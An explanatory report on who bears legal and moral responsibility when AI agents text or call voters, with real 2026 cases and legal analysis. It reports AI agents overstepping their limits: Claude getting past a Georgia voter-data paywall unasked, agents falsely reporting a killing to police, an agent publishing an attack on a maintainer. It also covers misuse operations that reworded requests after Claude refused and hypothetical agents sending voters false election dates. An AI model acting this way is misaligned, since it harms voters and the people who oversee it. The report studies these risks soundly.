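# Who Is Responsible When AI Agents Conduct Political Outreach

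## How an AI agent contacts voters, and who stands behind it

Political outreach means contacting voters to inform them, persuade them or get them to vote. American campaigns have long relied on volunteers and paid staff to do this door to door, by phone and increasingly by text. They now send billions of texts each election cycle, according to the study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, some candidates and groups gave part of this work to AI agents, which can hold thousands of text conversations a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

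If a volunteer gives a voter the wrong election date, the voter can blame the volunteer and usually the organisation that sent them. An AI agent is neither a person nor an employee, and several parties are behind it: the company that trained the underlying model, the company that built the texting service, the campaign that paid, and whoever typed in the instructions. Each may have only partly understood what the software would do.

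### What an agent is

Definitions of "AI agent" vary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes their common core as software that plans, decides and acts over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. Here "AI agent" means software built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email, text messaging or telephone lines.

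An AI agent consists of a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and surrounding software called scaffolding. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) point out in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* that a model alone has no memory and cannot start anything; it only returns text in response to text. Some of the scaffolding brings in information, such as a voter's reply or the wishes of the principal (the person or group the agent acts for). Some of it carries out actions, such as sending a text or placing a call, and the rest handles memory, planning and checks. The model and the scaffolding often come from different companies, which causes much of the difficulty in deciding who is responsible for what the agent does.

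Some products that vendors call agents would not pass a strict test. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents and included only those that could make at least three tool calls in a row unaided, change things outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions. A bot that only answers voters' questions from a campaign's briefing notes would probably fail. The index also cautions that words like "choose" and "pursue", when applied to software, are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intention, a distinction that matters when assigning blame.

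What can go wrong with an agent depends mostly on two properties, which IMDA calls action-space and autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent's tools and permissions allow it to do, and autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach its goal. An agent that can only send texts to a fixed list has a small action-space. If it also has a web browser, a payment card and a phone line, it can buy new phone numbers and call them.

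Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from the model's capability, and they grade it by the role left to the human user. At the lowest level, the user plans and calls on the agent for help. At the next level, the two work side by side, and at the one after that, the agent leads but asks for advice. Higher still, the user only approves critical steps, and at the top the user watches. (They call the user at the lowest level an "operator", but in what follows the operator is the person who configures an agent and starts it, however little they do afterwards.) On this view, if a campaign's texts go out without anyone checking them first, somebody decided to allow that, and blaming the AI leaves that decision out.

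But the person who made the decision did not thereby choose the particular texts. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the user hands over. The user sets the goal, and the agent works out how to achieve it and may change course as information comes in. A campaign can therefore know that it has given up control over the means without being able to predict what they will be. Much of the later argument about fault depends on how much weight to give that general knowledge.

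### An outreach run, step by step

A run starts with a goal set by the sponsor, which is the candidate, committee or group that pays for the outreach or on whose behalf it happens. In Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election, the sponsor was Defend Our Courts, a group that supported the liberal judge Chris Taylor, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The group used a vendor called Convos. A vendor is a company that builds an outreach service on a model and sells it to campaigns. An operator, who may work for the sponsor or the vendor, turns the goal into instructions and gives the agent material to use.

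Convos asks its clients for candidate biographies, platforms, policies and event information, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that for the Wisconsin race, the company also trained its product on election details that voters asked about. Offering voters these details is sensible, but a wrong answer from the software can cause someone to lose their vote.

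Next the operator loads a voter file, a list of registered voters to which campaigns and data brokers add phone numbers and other details. The operator can use AI at this stage, before sending any messages. In *Personalized Voter Outreach Can Be the Difference Maker in ’26*, a sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections, the founders of the vendor Overton Blue advertise software that "enriches" thin records from a voter file or a broker into a clearer picture of each voter.

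Then a person or a program picks the recipients. Defend Our Courts targeted voters it had identified as "undecided". No official register records which voters are undecided, so the label is always a guess, whether it comes from a pollster, a data broker or software.

The Republican strategist Eric Wilson says in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that a human writes and sends the opening message in almost all cases, and the AI takes over when the voter answers. Campaigns & Elections, by contrast, describes the Convos agent as sending the "starter texts" itself. Both can be true if a person drafts the words and the software sends them, but the difference matters for deciding who initiated the contact.

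The message then passes through a telephone carrier. Carriers require political campaigns to register with The Campaign Registry, which vets senders, according to *Political Text Messaging*, a guide for campaigns by the texting company Call Loop. The guide also says a campaign's texting platform must honour a reply of "STOP" at once.

When a voter writes back, the agent's software passes the message to the model, along with the campaign's instructions and material, and then sends the model's reply. Convos promises an answer within 30 seconds, in any language, which leaves little time for a person to read it first. The texting company Subtext says its candidate persona, built with the AI firm aKillion, needs no "manual oversight".

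Vendors' main reassurance is that the agent works only from approved material. Convos' co-founder told Wisconsin Public Radio that the product relied solely on data from Defend Our Courts. Restricting the material narrows what the agent talks about, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent states the material correctly. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win sells organising tools to progressives, told NPR that the risks outweigh the benefits because a chatbot can give false information and a voter can lead it into saying "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice. Rifkin sells a competing kind of service, so he has a commercial interest in the question, as the vendors do.

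Finally, the software logs the conversations. KSL reports that Convos gives campaigns detailed information on voters' most common questions, concerns and frustrations. Campaigns use such findings to shape later messages. Having a staff member read the findings and write the next message brings human judgement back into the process, but an agent that adjusts its own wording and contact list can run many rounds of outreach without anyone reviewing them.

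*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined case from commerce in which a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates until it is harassing customers. Much the same could happen if an agent were told to reduce lost support among undecided voters.

### What each party controls and can know

The table shows the usual arrangement when a vendor's service runs on a model that the developer hosts on its own computers. Contracts and products differ, and one person or company may fill more than one role.

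| Party | Controls | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (trains and supplies the model) | The model's training and built-in limits; access to the model | Text going into and out of the model; the account that pays for it | Whom the agent contacts; what its other tools do |
| Vendor (builds and sells the outreach service) | Scaffolding, tools, opt-out handling | Conversation logs; clients' settings | Weaknesses that the developer has not disclosed; how a client obtained its list |
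| Sponsor (pays, or benefits as the principal) | Goal, budget, approved material, often the list | The vendor's reports | How the model works; most single conversations, unless it asks |
| Operator (configures the agent and starts it) | Instructions and permissions for the run; when it stops | Whatever the service displays | What the agent will do next |
| Telephone carrier | Access to its network | The registered sender; the volume of traffic | Which model wrote a message, and on whose instructions |

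For Reed and colleagues, the central difficulty is that no single party has a full view. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt a model shape it for the setting where the harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically able. The final user understands the purpose but may never hear about the known failures. Reed and colleagues argue that placing every duty on one party makes it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. They would still hold the organisation that uses the agent primarily responsible, and give the others duties according to what each contributed and could have prevented.

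Of everyone involved, the voter sees the least. According to Chocron and colleagues, the person harmed sees the agent's conduct but not the account behind it, while the developer sees the account but not the conduct. Investigators can already use platform records and legal process to connect the conduct to the account, but only slowly and one case at a time. When an agent is run for a campaign, the account probably belongs to the vendor, so even a successful trace would lead to the vendor first, and investigators would need the vendor's records to identify the sponsor. If the operator runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer, the developer has no logs to search.

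Few companies are in the top row. Nearly all of the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed are built on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. These agents are general-purpose products, not campaign tools, but if campaign vendors use the same models, a handful of developers supply the models behind many campaigns' messages while knowing little about any of them.

European Union law recognises much the same chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the AI Act distinguishes between the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer who uses the system. It also warns that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto their customers, leaving responsibility with a party that lacks practical control. A vendor could do this to a campaign with a single contract clause in which the campaign warrants that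 everyone contacted has consented, even though the vendor's software adds people to the contact list.

The candidate may have no part in the outreach. Taylor stood to gain from the Wisconsin texts, but her campaign had not sponsored them, and a spokesperson told Wisconsin Public Radio that the campaign "can't control the activity of outside groups in this race."

### Three degrees of independence

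How much any of these parties can fairly answer for depends on how much they left to the software.

At the lowest degree of autonomy, reply-only, a person writes the opening message and the AI answers whoever responds. This is the ordinary commercial product of 2026. A human has decided whom to contact and why, so the AI can do something unexpected only in the wording of its replies. It still has considerable latitude, because some voters talk to a bot at length and the human is only an observer, in Feng and colleagues' sense, once a conversation is under way.

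A self-directing agent also chooses the recipients and the content. The sponsor supplies a goal, such as "raise support among undecided voters", and the agent decides who counts as undecided, where to find their numbers and what to tell them. Vendors sell both enriched voter data and agents that send their own opening texts. Good evidence that a campaign has combined these products and left all of its outreach to software is harder to find, partly because, as one vendor told NPR, clients are not keen on publicity.

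At the highest degree, no campaign asked for the contact. The agent may be off-instruction, meaning it did something nobody told it to do, or unsponsored, meaning a private person with no campaign behind them set it running. The operator of an unsponsored agent still had a purpose in running it, but the operator of an off-instruction agent may be as surprised by the contact as anyone else.

AI agents have acted outside their instructions in dealing with government and election systems, though not to campaign. In October 2026, Anthropic and Georgia officials disclosed that the company's Claude model had bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia voter data without human authorisation, according to Raw Story's *Horror as rogue AI smashes through paywall to grab voter data* (2026). The data were aggregate vote counts, which Claude accessed while working on an internal project. Officials found no foul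 play, according to the headline of Scripps News' *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026).

Earlier that month the New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents, acting on their own, had completed visa forms on a State Department site and falsely reported a killing to the Philadelphia police; Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes the Times report. The false tip is closer to outreach because it was an unrequested, untrue message to someone who had reason to take it seriously. Neither case involved persuading a voter, but they make it hard to treat a campaign agent departing from its instructions as a purely theoretical worry.

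Lazar and Cuéllar distinguish task-autonomy, the ability to carry out a given task without supervision, from role-autonomy, which includes choosing the tasks. Their 2025 analysis is based on agents with plenty of task-autonomy and little role-autonomy. Reply-only and self-directing agents fit that description because a person has still assigned the job, but the police tip fits it less well.

### Liability and moral responsibility

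Responsibility can be legal or moral, and people often confuse the two. Someone is legally liable if a court or regulator can order them to pay, to stop or to accept a penalty, and morally responsible if it is fair to blame them for what happened. Either can exist without the other. For example, an employer may owe damages for a driver's carelessness without having done anything blameworthy, and a campaign manager may deserve blame for a misleading text that breaks no law.

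Three bases of liability recur in the law on AI agents:

- Fault liability falls on a party that meant to do wrong or failed to take reasonable care.
- Strict liability falls on a party because of what it did or what its product caused, however careful it was.
- Vicarious liability makes one party answer for a wrong that someone else committed on its behalf, as employers do for their employees.

Fault is the hardest basis of liability to apply to AI agents. What counts as reasonable care depends on what a party could foresee, and Reed and colleagues doubt that people can foresee enough of what an autonomous system will do. But a vendor can predict that some voters will receive a false date if nobody checks, even if it cannot predict which ones, and it can act on that. Strict liability does not depend on foresight, but it sometimes holds a party liable when it could have done nothing. Vicarious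 liability seems to suit software that acts on a campaign's behalf, but the doctrine developed around human wrongdoers. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where no person meets the conditions for fair blame.

### An example

This report uses one invented case to compare the rules. A congressional campaign in California hires a vendor whose AI agent runs on another company's model. The agent is instructed to raise support among undecided voters, and no person approves its individual calls and messages.

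(a) The agent adds 3,000 mobile numbers to its list and calls them with an AI voice, although their owners never consented to hear from the campaign.

(b) The agent tells 400 voters the wrong election date.

(c) In a variant, a private individual with no tie to any campaign runs the same agent, and it does the same things.

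## What AI outreach has looked like in practice

The first widely reported AI campaign caller was Ashley, a synthetic voice that phoned thousands of Pennsylvania voters in December 2023 for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the companies that built Ashley said no campaign had used interactive, individually tailored AI calls before. Ashley's software generated a reply to whatever the voter had just said, whereas an ordinary robocall plays everyone the same recording.

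Ashley introduced itself as "an artificial intelligence volunteer for Shamaine Daniels' run for Congress", according to *A Democratic campaign deploys the first synthetic AI caller*. According to infonews.ca, Daniels' spokesperson Joe Bachman said some voters talked to it at length but many gave one-word answers, as they might to a bank's chatbot. Ashley was close to reply-only on the scale of independence. It spoke first, but with a set greeting and for a purpose the campaign had chosen, and it improvised only after somebody picked up.

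A month later a robocall in New Hampshire imitated Joe Biden's voice, and US regulators responded by restricting AI-voiced calls. The AI outreach that reporters described in 2026 was mostly by text.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns relied on texting before the AI vendors arrived. Political texting grew quickly in 2020, when candidates struggled to meet voters in person. Josh Justice, whose company Peerly sells texting software, told NPR he expected every House and Senate campaign to send texts in 2026. The number of campaigns that let AI write some of their texts is unknown. At the end of October, CBS News referred to "a growing number of campaigns" but gave no count. The more specific figures come from the companies that sell the service and from one group that bought it, all of which have a reason to make the outreach look large.

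| Vendor or sponsor | Period | What it reported | Reported to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convos (vendor) | 2025 | Work for 10 campaigns | NPR |
| Convos (vendor) | 2026, to July | Roughly half of its target of more than 100 campaigns | NPR |
| Vector Political (vendor) | 2026, to July | 2.5 million texts; 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | NPR |
| Defend Our Courts (sponsor, using Convos) | Before Wisconsin's April 2026 election | Texts to more than 1.1 million people; more than 10,000 replies | Wisconsin Public Radio |

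NPR also reports that Vector gets a reply rate of 5 to 10%, and that 10 to 20% of the people who reply exchange ten or more texts. Even a 5% reply rate on 2.5 million texts would mean 125,000 replies, at least four times the number of conversations Vector counts. Some people probably received several texts, which could explain part of the difference. Vector may also count only the longer exchanges as conversations, which would give between 12,500 and 50,000. In Wisconsin, only about 1 recipient in 110 replied.

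Most people who get these texts see only the opening message and never converse with the AI. For them, who wrote that message and who picked the recipients matter much more than what the model can say afterwards. The most important claim in the coverage is therefore Eric Wilson's statement that a person almost always writes and sends the first text. This statement is based on his informed impression rather than a count. Wilson runs the Center for Campaign Innovation, which promotes new tools to conservative campaigns, so he hears from many campaigns, mostly on one side, and he wants the technology to spread.

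The AI's replies still reach a lot of people. If the Wisconsin assistant had given a wrong election date to 4% of those who replied, it would have misled 400 voters, the same number as in the California example. Wisconsin Public Radio reported no such error. But Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told NPR that some people talk to his company's agent "for hours", and a conversation that long can easily go beyond what the campaign prepared for.

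The Wisconsin texts were open about using software. One offered answers from "a virtual assistant", the kind of disclosure that North Dakota and California now require by law. The cofounder of Defend Our Courts said he turned to Convos because most residents were still undecided less than two months before the vote. He has the same name, Joe Bachman, as the consultant who spoke for Daniels in 2023, and is probably the same person. Taylor won easily, so the result doesn't show whether the texts helped her.

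It is less clear what the software was. Convos cofounder Tom Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that it relies on the client's data, whereas ChatGPT and Gemini use large language models to create new content. Deseret News (2026) describes the company's models as "trained entirely" on a candidate's website, past remarks or favourite talking points. This is very unlikely to be literally true. Convos advertises that its software can converse in any language, and a candidate's website contains far too little text to teach a model to do that. CBS News more plausibly describes such products as general language models given approved material and instructions on how to engage voters.

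The distinction affects who might be held responsible for a mistake. If Convos had built its model from campaign material alone, there would be no separate developer. There probably is one, and a client who takes the sales description literally may not know it.

### The campaigns that talk about it

Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for a House seat in heavily Republican West Virginia, has discussed his use of AI more openly than most sponsors. He told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI", and he had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lacked local support. He nevertheless let chatbots text voters for him because he wanted more people to feel that the campaign was listening. He called this probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. A candidate who has weighed the decision this carefully can hardly claim later that he was unaware of the general risks of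 the vendor's technology.

Santalucia told NPR that candidates who use these vendors avoid publicity because they want to keep their "secret sauce" from rivals and do not know how the public will react. These are ordinary commercial reasons for caution, but the secrecy leaves voters with less information. Stefanie Party, an Ohio voter who was getting up to five political texts a day, told NPR that she could not tell who sent them, and that even an AI offering good information would leave her with "no idea who's on the other side of that."

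The named cases also give a misleading impression of who uses the technology. Daniels, Defend Our Courts and Parsi are all on the Democratic or liberal side, but experts told NPR that Republicans have been adapting to AI faster. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of political consultants in which 64% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats used AI daily in their work. The survey covered every use of AI, so it doesn't show that Republicans send more AI-written texts. Some uses don't involve contacting voters at all, such as polling the simulated voters that the company Aaru creates with AI agents. Still, Republicans are probably doing a good deal of AI outreach that nobody has described in public.

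In all of this commercial texting, the AI appears to reply to texts and do little or nothing else. The Convos agent may send its own opening texts, but the campaign still chooses the cause and supplies the material. No campaign described in the public accounts gave an agent a goal and let it find the voters itself.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

The clearest public example of an AI agent picking a target and publishing something about him comes from software development. In February 2026, an agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh by name after he rejected a change it had submitted to the code of Matplotlib. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in the Python programming language. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers to give a language model access to online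 accounts and tools. The agent's operator later contacted Shambaugh, but only anonymously, and denied having told the agent to write the post.

Outsiders cannot check the operator's denial. Shambaugh would have seen the same blog post whether the agent acted without a sponsor and outside its instructions, as the denial implies, or the operator used it as cover for a personal attack.

In any case, the operator could fairly be blamed for setting up an agent that could publish under its own name without anyone reading the text first. But Shambaugh had no identifiable person to blame or sue, and he heard from the operator only because the operator chose to write to him. The incident was not political, but it resembles part (c) of the California example, in which the agent is run by a private individual with no tie to a campaign. An agent set up the same way could just as easily publish an attack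 on a candidate or a county election official.

The Georgia election data incident is easier to assess because the company and the state both confirmed it. According to Curi and Isenstadt (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*, Claude was collecting public data for a statistics project when it got past a paywall. Anthropic told them that "without being asked to, the model requested a token to query a dashboard" of information that normally requires a fee. (A token is a digital pass that gives a program access to a site.) Claude obtained no individual voter records, and Anthropic says it has since added measures to block this kind of action.

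State officials played the incident down. A spokesperson for Georgia's Secretary of State said the agent had accessed public information "just as anyone else in this country can", as Wickert and Groves report in *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data* (2026). That description is generous, since anyone else would have had to pay, and Georgia officials acknowledged that Claude had bypassed a paywall. But Claude did not break into the voter registration system, and the harm seems to have been slight.

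Accounts differ on what Claude was doing at the time. Curi and Isenstadt say the incident happened during a training run. Wickert and Groves point to an Anthropic blog post of 9 October, apparently about the same case, in which a researcher was using the model Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project. If there was a researcher, an identifiable person asked for the data without asking for the shortcut, whereas in a training run there may have been nobody who wanted the data. The difference would matter in deciding whether to blame a particular employee, but much less in deciding whether to blame the company, because Anthropic was the developer, deployer and operator.

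The blog post did not name the agency, and Georgia's role became public only on 25 October. Anthropic had told the state and the White House weeks earlier, and a source told Curi and Isenstadt that the administration had urged Georgia to disclose the incident sooner. The public learned about the incident late even though the company cooperated and there was a single party to hold responsible.

The Georgia case is a mild example of an agent departing from its instructions. Claude pursued the goal it was given and went wrong only in how it got the data, which is a failure of what Reed and colleagues call solution autonomy. In political outreach, an agent told to find phone numbers for undecided voters could take the same sort of shortcut, and its operator might see only a longer contact list. In other incidents in 2026, some of them described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security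 efforts* (2026), agents took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests.

### Political operations that a developer found

Some people use AI for political work that they hide, and the developer may be the only outsider who can see it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company selected its most notable and novel cases, so the cases show what people have tried but not how often.

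Anthropic linked a commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian politics to a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. Its operators used Claude to build a system for profiling and targeting voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The system used census data and millions of voter records, and exploited divisions over race, religion and royalty. The platform also ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site, and its operators used Claude to produce dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Anthropic found no evidence that the material spread to genuine audiences.

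This is very different from a texting service that calls itself a virtual assistant, but both involve a developer, a vendor and a buyer. The buyer is the hardest to identify. Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister, but that does not show that he or his staff knew about it.

Claude refused some of the requests and identified one dossier as political defamation. The operators then toned down their wording and kept building. In a claim that a developer failed to take reasonable care, these refusals could help either side. They are evidence that the safeguards partly worked, but they also show that the company's own software had classified the work as harmful before the company closed the account, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have known.

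In a second case, one person in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news favouring the Awami League, which had lost power in 2024. A program requested the material in batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image-generation prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. Other software turned the output into videos and queued them for YouTube to reach rural supporters with limited literacy.

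In this operation, which Anthropic says ran "semi-autonomously with minimal human oversight", the operator had chosen the audience, slant and format in advance, and Claude wrote the text each time a program prompted it. The programs ran without supervision but left the model very little to decide, which suggests something simpler than a self-directing agent. They broadcast to an audience and did not contact voters individually. Anthropic found no proof that the Awami League had directed or paid for any of it. Like Taylor in Wisconsin, the party stood to benefit from outreach that it may have had no part in.

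The Bangladesh case also shows how much a vigilant developer can miss. Anthropic could read the requests, the name of the program ("fake_news_3.py") and the operator's remark that "no one knows the news is fake". It found matching videos on several channels but could not identify which channels had published the full output. The pictures probably came from another company's model, since Claude does not generate images, and that company would have seen only image prompts.

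People had a larger role in the Russian cases. Workers for state media outlets chose the material, used Claude to translate and rewrite it, and passed on the result, so these cases raise no question about AI autonomy. One of the workers spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the country's 2025 parliamentary election.

### How close agents have come to campaigning alone

None of these cases clearly shows an agent choosing its targets, writing political messages and sending them entirely on its own. Another operation in Anthropic's report may come closer than the Malaysian or Bangladeshi ones. Its organisers, aligned with the exiled Iranian opposition groups MEK and NCRI, used a shared AI agent to impersonate real people and recruit inside Iran. Recruitment, like voter outreach, involves dealing with individuals. But the people sharing the agent presumably gave it its tasks,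 so the case is weak evidence that it acted independently.

Outside politics, AI agents have already carried out most of the steps that automated political outreach would require. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to list people to deceive, register web domains, send fraudulent emails and monitor which attempts succeeded. People set the overall targets and otherwise stepped in mainly to refine the AI's instructions. An agent that found undecided voters, texted them and adjusted its approach would follow much the same steps, starting from a voter file. The technology for a self-directing campaign agent therefore seems to exist, but there is no documented case of a political campaign using it this way.

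That gap in the record is only weak evidence that no campaign has done it. Sponsors prefer to keep their use of AI quiet, and a text from an agent that chose its own recipients would look the same to a voter as one from an agent working through a list. A developer might notice the pattern in its logs, but only if the operator used a model the developer hosts.

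## General liability law for those who build and use AI agents

Suppose one of the 400 Californians who got the wrong election date turned up to vote a day late and wants compensation. No general federal statute says who pays for an AI agent's mistakes, so a court would turn to older rules about employees, carelessness and faulty products. The software itself would not be liable, and *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, notes that an AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court. The voter would have to sue a person or a company, and her chances would depend on which one she sues and what she can prove.

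### Agency law and the program as an instrument

In law, agency is a relationship in which one person, the agent, agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, under the principal's control. American courts often take the details from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors.

A paid canvasser has actual authority to do whatever she reasonably believes the campaign wants, based on what it has told her, even if it hasn't spelled out each step. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an assistant whose boss says only that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant probably has authority to choose the most expensive courier, because a reasonable person in that position would think so.

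Apparent authority depends on what outsiders can reasonably believe. If the campaign gives the canvasser a badge and a script, voters may assume she speaks for it, even on a subject it privately told her to avoid. Finally, a campaign ratifies an unauthorised act if it learns what happened and accepts it, for example by continuing to call numbers the canvasser had no permission to collect.

These rules would fit the California agent fairly well if it were a person. An instruction to raise support among undecided voters arguably implies permission to look for more of them, and a voter who gets a message in the candidate's name can reasonably think the campaign is behind it.

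But software cannot be an agent under the Restatement. A comment on section 1.04 classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". It adds that a program's malfunction has the same legal consequences as any other tool's, even if neither the designer nor the user anticipated it. In 2006, Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting, compared software agents to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine (Kolt 2025, *Governing AI Agents*).

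When an employee departs from instructions, the employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that the employee was pursuing private business. A tool has no private business, so the person using it cannot disown its output on that ground. The wrong date is therefore the campaign's own statement, but the campaign isn't automatically liable for it. Similarly, when a driver's brakes fail and cause a crash, the injured person still has to show careless driving, poor maintenance or a defect in the car.

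A Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024). The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. A page on the airline's website said he could not. Air Canada denied liability for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this as an argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

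The decision comes from a small-claims body in British Columbia and binds no other court. Moffatt's case was also easy, since he was a customer who relied on the chatbot's answer and lost a sum he could calculate. But the decision is still the clearest ruling that a deployer cannot treat its chatbot as a separate party.

The main weakness of the instrument rule is that it treats an AI agent like a typewriter, which has no discretion. Kolt argues that older descriptions of software as a machine that merely responds to its programming no longer fit systems that can plan, and even deceive. Making AI agents legal agents would also cause problems. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape an AI agent's behaviour. It adds that software cannot fulfil an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure,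 care and obedience, and is not deterred by the threat of liability.

### Delegation to software

Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to work out what tends to go wrong when someone hands over a task. He does not propose that courts apply agency law directly to software.

Kolt identifies four problems. The principal knows less than the agent about what the agent can do and has done. Instructions leave the limits of the agent's authority unclear. The agent may fail to serve the principal's interests, and it may pass work to other agents. His example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, without saying which customers it may target or how. An instruction to "raise support among undecided voters" is just as open. Employers deal with these problems through pay, supervision and sanctions, but Kolt doubts that such methods will work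 on software that makes decisions nobody can fully interpret, at a speed and scale no supervisor can match.

Kolt's most important point about liability is that agency law could create a perverse incentive. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has, so if courts applied that rule to AI uncritically, a campaign could reduce its exposure by supervising its agent less. Kolt would instead base liability on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. For the wrong date, this points towards the vendor, which can change how the service handles dates and will probably still exist after the election, when the campaign may have spent its money.

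The strongest objection is that the economics of delegation was developed for people, who have interests of their own. An AI agent that gets a date wrong isn't shirking or stealing, as an employee might. Kolt concedes that evidence of AI agents pursuing self-interest is limited. Desai and Riedl prefer to treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid, and then prevent those harms through engineering. Much of their case relies on APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to one another. An outreach agent with no interface for adding phone numbers can't add 3,000 of them, whatever its instructions seem to imply.

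This is a good objection to managing software as if it were staff, but it supports Kolt's view of who should pay. If a vendor can block an action by leaving out a tool, it is hard to excuse a vendor that supplied the tool and imposed no limit. The review *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) criticizes this literature for relying on common law and neglecting civil law and other traditions. That makes the literature less useful in most of Europe, though not in California.

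### Negligence and the care a campaign owes

Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for harm caused by its own carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or controlling an agent. Kolt suggests a similar rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI. California can reach nearly the same result under existing law, because its Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused damage as a result.

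No court appears to have decided what ordinary care requires of a campaign that texts voters through an AI agent. Precautions against sending the wrong election date are easy to take. The vendor can have the software copy the date from an official calendar instead of letting the model generate it. Before launch, someone can test the agent in several languages with questions voters are likely to ask. Once the agent is in use, staff can read a sample of the logs each day, and if they find an error, they can stop the agent and text a correction to everyone it misled. Courts commonly weigh the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and size of the harm, so a campaign that took none of these steps would look careless.

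Foreseeability is a harder issue. Kolt questions whether limiting liability to foreseeable harm suits software whose behavior is so hard to predict. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reports that scholars increasingly doubt that rules designed for human conduct and predictable machines are adequate. But usually only the general kind of harm must be foreseeable, and it is easy to foresee that an agent might give voters the wrong election date.

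Each publicised incident of an agent exceeding its instructions makes it harder to argue that nobody expected a texting agent to collect thousands of new numbers. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence of poor safeguards.

### Judging AI by what is reasonable

Negligence does not depend on intent, but many other legal rules do. A politician who sues for defamation, for instance, must show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If an AI agent texts voters a false claim that a politician committed a crime, and no one at the campaign reads the text first, no person may have had the required state of mind.

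In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) want to close this loophole so that nobody owes less care because they replaced a human agent with software. When the law cannot tell what a person intended, or when the actor is a company and has no mind, it can presume that the actor intended the foreseeable consequences of an act, or it can compare the actor's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin would apply both methods to AI. Where a rule requires knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the software behaved reasonably.

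They describe three grounds for holding people liable: what an AI program does on their behalf, carelessness in designing, training or supervising it, and offering others a program that creates foreseeable risks. For false statements by a language model, they compare the developer to the maker of a badly designed product rather than to a careless journalist. They say the developer should choose training material carefully, filter and test the model's output, and keep updating the model. Users should check damaging claims before publishing them.

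Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, challenge the assumption that the law should treat AI agents as lacking intentions. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional. This would not make the software a legal person. In a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, attribution of intent "can operate without status". Suppose an agent found that messages with false election dates kept an opponent's supporters at home, and began sending them. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the campaign had taken reasonable care. Gervais and Nay's approach might let a court treat the messages as deliberate deception and attribute them to the campaign, which would describe what happened more accurately.

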